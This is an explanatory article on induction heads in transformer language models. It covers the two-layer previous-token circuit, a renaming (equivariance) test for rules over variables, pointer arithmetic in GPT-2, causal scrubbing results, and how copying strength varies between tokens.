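# Induction Heads: Copying in Transformers and the Question of Rules over Variables

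## What a rule over variables is, and how attention moves information

An induction head is a component that forms inside transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat", then "on", and so on to the end of the sentence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found and named these heads in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied them in models of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Both groups worked at the AI company Anthropic. Ordinary attention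 heads acquire this behaviour during standard training, without anyone building it in (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

In this description, A and B stand for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues write that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are", and they contrast it with a fixed table of n-gram statistics, which stores how often short runs of tokens occur. If they are right, a network trained only to predict text has learned a rule over variables, which critics of neural networks had long treated as the distinguishing feature of a different kind of system. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as such a rule and partly on how the head works internally.

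### Operations over variables

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defined a rule over variables precisely enough to test in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), in the chapter *Relations between Variables*. He starts with ordinary computer programs. A line of code that multiplies the cost of an item by the number ordered works for any cost and any number, because the programmer wrote it in terms of two variables and the machine substitutes whatever values they hold. An operation defined by substitution treats familiar and unfamiliar values alike.

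Marcus concentrates on functions that are universally quantified, meaning they apply to everything in their domain ("for all x such that x is a verb stem"), and one-to-one, meaning each output comes from a single input. The simplest is the identity function, f(x) = x, which amounts to copying. He insists that the functions be one-to-one because every new input then requires a new output, so no previously stored output can be correct. A function like "is this number odd?" has only two outputs, so we learn much less from a right answer about how the system reached it.

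A rule over variables differs from a table of stored pairs. In Marcus's example, the table maps 1 to Adam, 2 to Eve, 3 to Cain and 4 to Abel. Someone who knows only this table cannot work out what 5 maps to, and adding an entry for 5 would not help them with 6.

An example from the same chapter shows the difference. Suppose a learner sees 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and must then supply the partner of 1111. The people Marcus asked said 1111. A small network he trained on data of this sort generally produced 1110, which fits the evidence equally well because every output so far has ended in 0. Marcus still accepts that networks can contain rules. He says that a network whose connections carry each input digit to the matching output digit has essentially the wiring diagram of a chip that copies, and he counts it as implementing the rule. His further claim, that the capacity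 for such rules is innate, does not follow from the definition. A copying rule found inside a trained transformer would therefore be an instance of what Marcus defined, and would count only against the view that training could never produce one.

The A B … A pattern fits this definition with a small adjustment, because it has two variables. A role is a place in the pattern, such as "the present token" or "the token that followed it last time", and a filler is the item in that place, such as "cat" or "sat". The operation takes both fillers and returns the second, f(A, B) = B. With A held fixed, this is the identity function on B, so Marcus's point about memorising also applies, since each new B needs a new output. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a table that did the same job would need an entry for each.

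Before Marcus's book, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) contrasted neural networks with what it called Classical models of the mind. In a Classical model, complex representations have parts, and processes operate on them according to their form. For example, one operation takes any expression of the form P&Q and yields P, whatever P and Q are. In the simple networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one node stands for "A&B", another for "A", and a connection makes the first excite the second. That connection doesn't help the network get from "C&D" to "C". They allowed that a network might implement a Classical machine, so whether a particular trained network does is an empirical question. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) record two common replies, that specialised networks can be more systematic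 than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed and that people can be less systematic. They add that in transformers information at one position can direct attention to another, which resembles the memory addressing of symbolic computing.

### One attention head, step by step

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which is a column of a learned matrix $W_E$. At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the embedding. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its result back. After the last layer, another learned matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts the vector at the last position into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability.

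With no layers between the embedding and the unembedding, the whole model is the product $W_U W_E$. Elhage and colleagues observe that because its prediction depends only on the current token, the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Attention heads provide that access. A layer contains several heads that work in parallel. $x_j$ denotes the residual-stream vector at position j. To update position i, a head does the following.

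1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from its own position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ from every position j up to and including i.
2. It scores each position by the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, which is large when query and key point the same way.
3. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, giving attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so a modest lead in score turns into most of the attention.
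4. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position and adds the values up in proportion to the weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position i.

The first three steps determine which positions the head reads from, and the last two determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues call these parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. For a head in the first layer, ignoring positional information, each circuit becomes a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. An entry of the QK table, $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, is the score for attending from a current token to an earlier one. An entry of the OV table, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, is the amount by which attending to that earlier token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token.

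The separation causes errors. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that promotes "mind" in "keep … in mind" and "bay" in "keep … at bay". At both "in" and "at", the head attends back to "keep", and what it then adds depends only on "keep". So it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", errors that they call bugs.

So attention alone does not provide a rule over variables. A first-layer head is a compressed look-up table, and so are many heads that copy. In one one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads had OV circuits that on the whole raised the probability of whatever token the head attended to. This copying was general, but the heads' QK circuits mostly picked out tokens that learned statistics made plausible at that point, so when they copied depended on the specific words. An induction head must be general both in what it copies and in when it copies. Its keys must also carry the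 identity of the preceding token, which an earlier head has to supply.

### The renaming test

"Regardless of what A and B are" has an exact counterpart. Let f be the function that takes a sequence of tokens x to a probability distribution over the next token. Let π be a permutation of the vocabulary, in other words a consistent renaming that sends each token to exactly one token and leaves none out. Write πx for the sequence with every token renamed, and πf(x) for the distribution in which π(t) receives the probability that t had before. The operation is content-independent if

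$$f(\pi x) = \pi f(x) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi.$$

Under a rule over variables, renaming the input renames the prediction in the same way and changes nothing else. Mathematicians call this equivariance. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) states it for any group of transformations: if an element of the group acts on the input, the same element acts on the output.

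The ideal induction rule passes the renaming test. It gives each token t a probability equal to the share of the current token's earlier occurrences that were followed by t. If the current token has not occurred before, all tokens are equally probable. The rule only checks whether two tokens are the same, and a one-to-one renaming never changes that.

A table of word-pair statistics fails the test unless it stores nothing about particular words. Let B(t | a) be the stored probability that token t follows token a. The test requires B(π(t) | π(a)) = B(t | a) for every π. If π swaps "Obama" with "banana" and leaves every other token unchanged, including "Barack", then B(banana | Barack) must equal B(Obama | Barack). The same argument applies to any two tokens other than the present one, so all of them must be equally likely to come next. A table that passes therefore has only one adjustable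 number, the probability that a token repeats itself.

The weights have to stay fixed throughout. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) contains a similar-looking lemma in which the weights change. It states that renaming the tokens and reordering the embedding and output matrices to match leaves any transformer's predictions unchanged apart from the new names. This holds even for a pure bigram model, and it shows only that the numbering of the vocabulary is arbitrary.

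A useful language model as a whole ought to fail the test, since it should have learned, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, built models that pass it. They require a sequence and its renamed version to have the same probability, so that "a big banana" is exactly as likely as "e cop cekeke". This implies the condition on next-token predictions above, because a next-token probability is the probability of the longer sequence divided by that of the shorter one. They drew a new random vector for each token in every training sequence, so the network could learn nothing about any particular token. With a vocabulary of single characters and 511 characters of context, the model reached a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options it is choosing among) of 3.38, against 2.00 for a standard model.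 That is surprisingly good, but Huang and colleagues call the condition far too strong for most practical purposes. For induction heads, it makes more sense to test the contribution of the head or circuit, or the model's behaviour on random tokens, where learned word pairs don't help.

A single head also can't be expected to treat all tokens exactly alike. An OV table that did so would have one number along its diagonal and another everywhere else. With 50,000 tokens, its rank would be at least 49,999 unless the two numbers were equal, but a head often passes everything through only 64 or 128 dimensions, which limits the rank to that number. Giving the correct token the highest score is far easier. Distinct vectors of equal length each have their largest dot product with themselves, even in two dimensions, so a narrow head could favour the correct token every time, though by margins that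 vary from token to token. A graded measure therefore suits this better than pass or fail. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (2022) defines one, called the equivariance error, for models of scenes with replaceable objects. It is an average mismatch over replacements and is zero for a perfectly equivariant function.

The renaming test is stricter than Marcus's definition when it covers the full vocabulary. His rule for verb stems applies only to verb stems, so a fair test of it would swap verb stems only with one another. Some rules depend on particular words, and the method does not cover them. *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance* (2024) discusses an earlier attempt to get networks to generalise through word permutations, and notes that replacing "and" with "after" in a command changes the output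 in a way that no word-for-word substitution can reproduce. A system that fails the full-vocabulary test may therefore still follow a narrower rule.

Passing also leaves open which mechanism a network uses, because a table with 2.5 billion correct entries would satisfy the equation exactly. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue more generally that a network's inputs and outputs are not enough to identify the mechanism between them, and they recommend intervening on its internal parts.

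### Four questions to put to each case

The questions below draw on work by Marcus, by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, and by the philosopher Martin Davies. Smolensky proposed a way for networks to bind values to variables by multiplying vectors, and Davies asked what it takes for a system to know a rule tacitly. None of them grouped the questions this way, and a circuit can do well on some and badly on others.

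1. Does the operation hold for every filler? This is Marcus's requirement, and the renaming test is its exact form. The hard cases are tokens that the model rarely or never met in training.
2. Does one mechanism serve all fillers? The question comes from Davies, who requires a causal common factor, a single internal mechanism behind all the transitions that fit the pattern. The completed table of 2.5 billion entries gives the right answer every time and fails here.
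3. Is the filler bound to its role by something reusable? A network could devote a separate unit to each combination, one for "cat as the previous token" and another for "dog as the previous token". Smolensky's proposal applies the same operation to any filler and any role. Transformers can at least learn something of the sort: *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports a model that came to use its residual stream as an addressable memory, with no symbolic operations built in.
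4. Does the operation reach patterns whose tokens have not yet occurred in the text? Marcus trained an older type of network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", and it did not continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Put all of this into one text and the ideal induction rule does poorly as well. The last token is "a", which "rose" has followed twice, "lily" twice and "blicket" once, so "blicket" gets a probability of one in five. The rule passes the renaming test perfectly and still misses a pattern that readers pick up at once. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a separate set of heads in large models that perform induction over abstract variables in place of literal tokens, which would be one way to close the gap.

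## The two-layer circuit that completes a repeated pair

To find out how an induction head gets keys that carry the preceding token, Elhage and colleagues analyzed a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no multilayer perceptrons, the blocks between attention layers that process each position separately. They left these blocks out because they had made little progress in understanding them. The omission is large, since the blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but it let the researchers write each prediction as a sum of paths from the input tokens to the output logits and read what each path does from the weights.

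### Why one layer is not enough

Suppose a text ends in A B … A. To predict B, a head at the last A has to attend to the earlier B. In the first layer, the key at B's position depends only on B and perhaps on its place in the text, so nothing in it records that A came just before.

One-layer models can complete some repeated names. Tokenizers usually store a name such as " Ralph" as one token when a space precedes it, and split it into "R" and "alph" when none does. Elhage and colleagues found heads that, at "R", attend back to " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely as the next token. The model must learn a separate table entry for each name it completes this way, so the behavior only resembles induction.

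Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that more training would not remove the limit. They define the task exactly. At each position the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the present token, or a blank symbol if there was none. (*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the task has several variants, each with a slightly different solution.)

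Their proof turns the model into a means of sending messages. Alice holds a string of k bits, $f_1, \ldots, f_k$, and Bob holds a number $i^*$ between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Since Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, her message must contain at least k bits. Now write a text of the form

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2\, \ldots\, e_k\, f_k\, ?$$

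where $e_i$ is "?" for $i = i^*$ and 0 for every other i. A model that completes repeated pairs must answer the final "?" with $f_{i^*}$. In a single attention layer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over positions. What each $f_i$ adds to the two sums behind that average is the same wherever Bob put his "?". Alice can therefore total the contributions of all her bits in advance, send Bob a short summary for each head, and leave him to add the rest. With h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision, the message is about $hmp$ bits long. It has to contain k bits, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

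A two-layer model avoids this limit. Sanford and colleagues note that it needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows as the logarithm of the text's length, provided the vocabulary size does not exceed that length. The theorem about one-layer models covers only those that get every sequence right, so a one-layer model could still approximate the rule or succeed on short texts.

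The proof also assumes that a key depends only on the token at its own position and on where that position is. Olsson and colleagues removed that restriction in an experiment. They gave each head a learned number α and blended each key with the key one place earlier:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here σ squeezes α into the range from 0 to 1. Ordinary one-layer models had shown little in-context learning, but one-layer models with these "smeared" keys developed it, evidently because their keys included information about the previous token.

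### Shifting the key by one position

An ordinary transformer gets the same shift by using two heads in succession.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. It writes to different dimensions from those that hold the present token, so the two don't overwrite each other.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the last A computes its query from its own token, A.
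3. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. B follows A, so the key at B's position represents A, and the query matches it.
4. The head attends to B. Its OV circuit reads B's own identity, which is still in the residual stream, and raises the logit of B.

Elhage and colleagues call step 3 K-composition, because one head's output goes into a later head's keys. In Q-composition, the output goes into the queries. In V-composition, it goes into the values, and the two heads together act like one extra head. To check whether V-composition mattered in this model, they froze the attention patterns and ran the model several times, each time letting information pass through one more head. The paths through two heads improved the model's predictions very little.

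Elhage and colleagues also located the circuit in the algebra. After the first layer, the vector at a position is the token's embedding plus the output of each first-layer head. With 12 heads, the vector is a sum of 13 pieces. A second-layer attention score is the product of a query and a key, each built from these 13 pieces, so it expands into 169 terms. They write each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. $A_q$ describes where the query's information came from, $A_k$ describes where the key's information came from, and $W$ is a table that scores every pair of tokens. The tensor product ⊗ means that each part acts on its own side of the calculation.

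The induction circuit corresponds to one of these terms, $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. Id is the identity, so the query's information comes from its own position. $A^{h_{-1}}$ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head. Written out for a query at position i and a key at position j, the term is

$$s(i,j) = \sum_m A^{h_{-1}}_{jm}\, W[t_i, t_m], \qquad W = W_E^T W_Q^T W_K\, W_O^{h_{-1}} W_V^{h_{-1}} W_E$$

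where $t_i$ is the token at position i, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the induction head, and the matrices marked $h_{-1}$ belong to the previous-token head. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one place back, the sum has only one nonzero part and the score becomes $W[t_i, t_{j-1}]$. The induction head then compares the present token with the token before each candidate. For this to produce matching, W must have its large entries on the diagonal, where both tokens are the same.

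This score does not depend on the candidate's own identity. An attention map of the induction head alone is therefore misleading, because it shows attention on B but not that the preceding A caused it.

More elaborate induction heads can require two tokens to match instead of one. They have an additional term of the form $A^{h_{-1}} \otimes A^{h_{-2}} \otimes W$, which compares the token before the present one with the token two places before the candidate. Elhage and colleagues call the two-head version the minimal way to make an induction head, and they report that other two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends further back, presumably to match more than one token.

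### A worked example

In a small example, the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the sequence is D A B C A. Each token has a one-hot vector, a list of four numbers with a single 1 and the rest 0, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). Each position holds eight numbers, four in a "current" slot and four in a "previous" slot. The embedding puts the token's vector in the current slot. The previous-token head copies each position's current slot into the previous slot of the next position.

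At the final A, the induction head takes its query from the "current" slot and compares it with the "previous" slot at each position. In this example, a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0.

| Position | Current slot | Previous slot | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | empty | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | D | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

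The softmax turns the score of 5 into $e^5 = 148.4$ and each 0 into 1. The total is 152.4, so position 3 receives 148.4/152.4 = 0.974 of the attention. The head then copies the current slot of each position in proportion to the attention that position receives. The output contains 0.974 of B, 0.013 of A (which occupies two positions), and 0.007 each of C and D, so the head promotes B.

If the tokens are renamed so that A becomes C, B becomes D, C becomes A, and D becomes B, the text reads B C D A C and the query is C. Position 3 is the only position whose previous slot holds C, so it again scores 5 and gets 0.974 of the attention. Its current slot holds D, the new name for B, so the head promotes D by exactly as much as it promoted B. All five attention weights stay the same.

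The head's QK table is 5 times the identity matrix, and its OV table is the identity matrix. Renaming the tokens applies the same reordering to the rows and columns of each table, which leaves both tables unchanged. This holds for all 24 renamings of four tokens, so the toy circuit passes the renaming test exactly.

Without the previous-token head, the circuit fails because all the previous slots are empty. Every position scores 0, so the induction head spreads its attention evenly, with 0.2 on each position. Retraining the head to take its keys from the current slot doesn't help, because the query A then matches the two positions that hold A. Each receives 0.495 of the attention, so the head copies A, and B gets 0.003. A single layer can find the earlier A, but the token to copy is one position to the right.

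The toy is unrealistic in two ways. First, its text is short. In a text of 2,048 tokens with one match, a score of 5 would give the match only about 7% of the attention, because the other 2,047 positions would together outweigh it. Getting back to 97% takes a score of about 11.2, so the match's margin over the other positions has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Second, the toy has no good way to handle text without a match. Elhage and colleagues observe that when trained induction heads find no match, they attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing. The toy head has no such token, so it would copy a blend of all the tokens.

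The second is the width of the residual stream. One-hot slots for 50,000 tokens would need 100,000 dimensions, but the stream has 768 in these small models. With so few dimensions, a trained head's margins vary from token to token.

### Evidence from the trained model

Elhage and colleagues supported their account with three kinds of evidence. The first was a composition score, which measures how strongly a second-layer head reads what a first-layer head writes. For K-composition it is

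$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the second head ignores the dimensions that the first head writes to, the product of the matrices is small. They subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would get. The published figure showed strong K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and almost no other composition. That first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the present token and the one two places back.

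The figure was wrong. Co-author Chris Olah later added a correction that traced the error to a library for multiplying large matrices quickly. Swapping two factors doesn't change the trace or nonzero eigenvalues of their product, but someone had also swapped them when computing the Frobenius norm, which can change. For instance, let P have a single 1 in its top right corner and Q a single 1 in its top left corner, with zeros elsewhere. Then PQ has norm 0, while QP has norm 1.

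By accident, the faulty score measured how much an induction head's query used the subspace that the previous-token head had written to. Induction heads should have this property, so the score highlighted the induction circuit and filtered out other connections. In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This contradicts the original claim that the simple circuit was the only composition in the model.

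The second kind of evidence comes from the two tables. If the account is right, both W and the OV table should mostly map a token to itself. An eigenvector of such a table is a weighted set of tokens that the table returns multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the set together raise their own scores. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of its two tables were, and all the induction heads fell in the corner where both were strongly positive.

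This isn't quite circular, a concern they considered because they had picked out these heads for their large K-composition. A large composition score could come from a table that matched tokens to the wrong partners, and the score doesn't constrain the OV table at all.

The eigenvalue test is weaker on whether the rule holds for every token. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues show that tokens raise their own scores on average. Individual tokens can still be exceptions, as Elhage and colleagues point out. For example, the table

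$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

has two positive eigenvalues, about 4.3 and 0.7, yet the first token lowers its own score by 1. With 50,000 tokens, a head could fail on a good many of them and still look like a copier.

For their third kind of evidence, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and showed the model the resulting sequence three times in a row. Even there, the second-layer heads they had identified attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. The researchers weighted each attention value by the length of the value vector at that position, so that attention to the start token, where that vector is short, would not count as copying. This is good evidence that the heads don't depend on familiar word pairs, although one displayed sequence isn't enough to estimate an error rate across the vocabulary.

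### A second algorithm: pointer arithmetic

The models that Elhage and colleagues studied use positions only to compute queries and keys. Positional information never enters the residual stream, so no head can copy it from one token to another. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the residual stream at each token contains a position vector as well as a token vector. This makes a second algorithm possible, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 uses it.

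In the sequence D A B C A, an earlier head at the final A attends to the first A, at position 2. It copies the vector for position 2 into the final A's residual stream. The induction head shifts this vector to represent position 3 and uses the result as its query. Its keys represent positions, so it attends to position 3 and copies B. This is called Q-composition because the earlier head's output goes into the induction head's query.

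Adding one to an address is easy if the position vectors are sinusoidal. If one pair of dimensions holds $(\cos \omega p, \sin \omega p)$ for position p, rotating that pair through the angle ω gives $(\cos \omega(p+1), \sin \omega(p+1))$, the vector for the next position. A rotation is a matrix, so the head can build it into its weights. The rotated vector is the query, and its dot product with the key for position j is $\cos \omega(p+1-j)$, which peaks at j = p + 1. Pairs with different values of ω together identify the position.

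*Induction heads—illustrated* calls this handling of addresses pointer arithmetic and says that heads using it seem to form less easily than K-composition heads, though much of that depends on the architecture. Transformers can apparently rederive positions that aren't supplied, so a model like the one Elhage and colleagues studied might in principle use this method too, but the walkthrough reports no known case.

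Both algorithms use one match and one shift. The previous-token circuit shifts first, labelling every position with the preceding token before anything has repeated, and matches later. The pointer circuit reverses this order. In their ideal forms, both pass the renaming test, so that test could not distinguish them.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The phrase "induction head" has two meanings. Elhage and colleagues introduced it for heads in a two-layer model and explained them by the circuit described above. Olsson and colleagues, who wanted to find such heads in models far too large to take apart, defined them by behaviour. They require two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

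- Prefix matching: the head attends to earlier tokens that came right after an occurrence of the present token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token that induction would predict. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that heads form a continuum on these measures, although one group scores well above chance. They used random tokens to exclude simpler copying heads, which attend to earlier words that would plausibly come next, whether or not the current token has appeared before.

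*Some common confusion about induction heads*, written after six months of interpretability research at Redwood Research, argues that readers often conflate the two definitions. They combine the circuit found in the two-layer model with the importance of induction heads in larger models, and conclude that researchers understand how induction works in large models. A head that follows the two-head circuit also satisfies the behavioural definition, but the converse is false. The pointer heads in GPT-2, for example, behave like induction heads without using a previous-token head to build their keys.

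Random text also removes most of what a head might otherwise respond to, so a head that does something complicated on ordinary prose may fall back on copying. In GPT-2 small, researchers had already described a circuit for predicting the indirect object of a sentence, which includes heads they called induction heads and others they called name movers. The outputs of the induction heads go to later heads, which affect the name movers. Although the two kinds of head have different jobs, two of each score in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying.

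Some heads meet only half of the behavioural definition. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few that match the prefix strongly but lower the logit of the token they attend to. They don't count as induction heads, though their QK circuits may do the same thing. The author's reply to a reader of the Redwood essay also mentions heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant text but score low on the induction measures. The researchers detected these heads by replacing the distant text with text from another document and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became.

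A good score on random tokens is evidence that copying works for arbitrary fillers, at least for the tokens in the sample. To find out whether a single mechanism does the copying, researchers have to intervene on the connections between the heads.

### Testing the circuit by replacing its inputs

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported one such intervention in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. Removing a head raises the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, and he calculated how much of that increase each idealised version avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, he substituted attention to exact A B … A matches, or to the first token when there was no match. This avoided about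 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row avoided a further 10%.

Redwood Research then ran a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The method turns an explanation into a claim about which inputs each part of a model uses. The experimenters rewrite the model so that every path between heads can have its own input, then feed text from an unrelated document into each path that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should hardly change.

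The group applied this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including one previous-token head and two induction heads. It measured the model's loss on web text, counting only predictions made after tokens for which induction tends to be more useful than word-pair statistics. The loss was normally 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' input came entirely from unrelated text. The difference of 0.053 is the heads' contribution, and the group scored each explanation by how much of that contribution the scrubbed model kept.

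In the simple explanation, the induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys come only from the previous-token head acting on the token one place back. Each row of the table after the first relaxes or refines this explanation. The figures are the percentages of the heads' contribution recovered when the experimenters scrubbed the queries, the keys, the values, or all three at once.

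| What the explanation allows the induction heads to use | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple circuit only | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also three heads treated as attending only to the present token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
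| Also known irregularities of the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The 35% in the top row is lower than any of the three separate figures, and in every row the combined figure is within two points of the product of the three. The errors seem to compound, so an explanation that is fairly accurate about each input can still do badly overall. A bad explanation can score below zero and a lucky one above 100, so the percentages are not true shares. The explanations recovered less on all tokens than on those selected as good for induction.

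How much the 35% counts against the simple account depends on what the later rows had to add. Its biggest weakness was in the queries, and three first-layer heads were responsible for much of it. These heads attend to every copy of the current token in the text. The copies all have the same embedding, so the heads write much the same output wherever the copies appear. That output is in effect a second version of the current token, and the induction heads use it. Their queries still represent the current token, as the simple account requires, but the information reaches them by more than one route.

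Taking the last three tokens into account changes the rule. The heads may respond more strongly to X A B … X A, where two tokens match, than to a match on A alone. A longer match is still an operation on roles, so it would pass the renaming test. The researchers also suggested that the keys might let the head copy only certain Bs, which would make the operation depend on particular words. The scrubbing does not distinguish between these two possibilities. *Some common confusion about induction heads* calls the two-head circuit probably the best short description of these heads, but leaves open whether it is mostly right with details missing or covers only a small part of what they do.

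The last row shows a clearer departure from content-independence. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. The tokenizer splits the apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". After "a" or "an" it often attends two places back, and at a full stop it gives unusual weight to the full stop itself. Adding a short list of such cases to the explanation raised recovery from 86% to 89%. These exceptions may well help on English prose, where a quotation mark or an article gives little information about what comes next. But they depend on particular words and marks, so a renaming that swapped "an" with "cat" would change where the head attends.

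## Copying random, rare and undertrained tokens

Causal scrubbing found exceptions in where the heads attend on English prose, but it did not measure whether the copying works equally well for every token. Olsson and colleagues write that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are", but they qualify this in a footnote. They write there that induction heads "seem to largely decouple A and B", and they allow that some heads may specialise in certain kinds of A or B.

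Decoupling is weaker than content-independence. Suppose a head raises the logit of B by a(A) + b(B), where each token has its own strengths a and b. Such a head stores nothing about pairs, so it can complete a pair that never occurred in training. But it passes the renaming test only if neither a nor b varies from token to token. If a is 3 for "cat" and 1 for "affidavit", replacing "cat" with "affidavit" as A throughout the text lowers the logit of the right answer by 2, which divides its odds by about 7. The footnote therefore leaves open how much the strength of copying varies between tokens.

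### Fifty thousand tokens through 64 dimensions

A head is too narrow to treat all tokens exactly alike, so its copying can be expected to vary between tokens. In GPT-2 small, each head has 64 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. The head and the unembedding compare vectors by dot products, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Storage is not the limit, since about 16 bits are enough to identify one token in 50,000.

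A rough calculation shows how tightly 50,000 tokens fit into 64 dimensions. Suppose every token has a random vector of length 1. Its dot product with itself is 1, while its dot products with the other tokens scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125, and the largest of these is typically about 0.5. (In the full 768 dimensions of the residual stream, the largest would be about 0.15.) If the model multiplies these scores by 10 before the softmax, the right token gets only about 17% of the probability, because the small probabilities of tens of thousands of wrong tokens add up. Multiplying by 20 instead gives the right token 99.8%.

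So a narrow head can copy a whole vocabulary if it writes strongly enough. But trained token vectors aren't random, and related tokens tend to lie close together. With the same factor of 20, a token with a single neighbour at a dot product of 0.9 would get about 88% of the probability, and nearly all the rest would go to the neighbour.

This should affect matching less than copying. To match, the head only has to distinguish A from the other tokens in the text, perhaps a few thousand, whereas to copy, it has to distinguish B from the entire vocabulary. The position of B must also hold a copy of A, which has to be compressed if the two occupy separate dimensions, as in the simple account. Alternatively, the previous-token head may write A with its sign flipped, so that the position holds B − A. The induction head would then copy B − A to the final position, which already holds A, and the sum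 would be B. This saves space, but it works only if the copied A is accurate enough to cancel the A already there.

### Measuring the copying token by token

An informal experiment on a two-layer attention-only model measured the variation. The model has 256 dimensions and eight heads, so each head works in only 32. The experimenter built sequences of the form … A B … A from random tokens, with ten random tokens in each gap, and recorded the probability of B at the end. As a baseline, the same tokens went in again with everything except the final A shuffled, so that B almost never came right after A. The measure, called induction strength, is the difference in log-odds:

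$$S = \log\frac{P_{\text{seq}}(B)}{1-P_{\text{seq}}(B)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{shuf}}(B)}{1-P_{\text{shuf}}(B)}$$

An S of 2.3 means the order of the tokens multiplied the odds of B by ten. Because the shuffled text also contains B, a head that promotes anything already in the text raises both terms, and its effect cancels out. The effect of a learned tendency for B to follow A also mostly cancels out. If copying were fully content-independent, S would be about the same for every token.

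The experimenter tested the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary, using each as A in 256 sequences and as B in 256. Induction strength was quite high for almost all of them, which mostly rules out the possibility that the model makes up for its narrow heads by copying only some tokens. But induction strength varied greatly between tokens, and about as much for A as for B. That similarity doesn't follow from the capacity argument, since B is the token that must be copied accurately.

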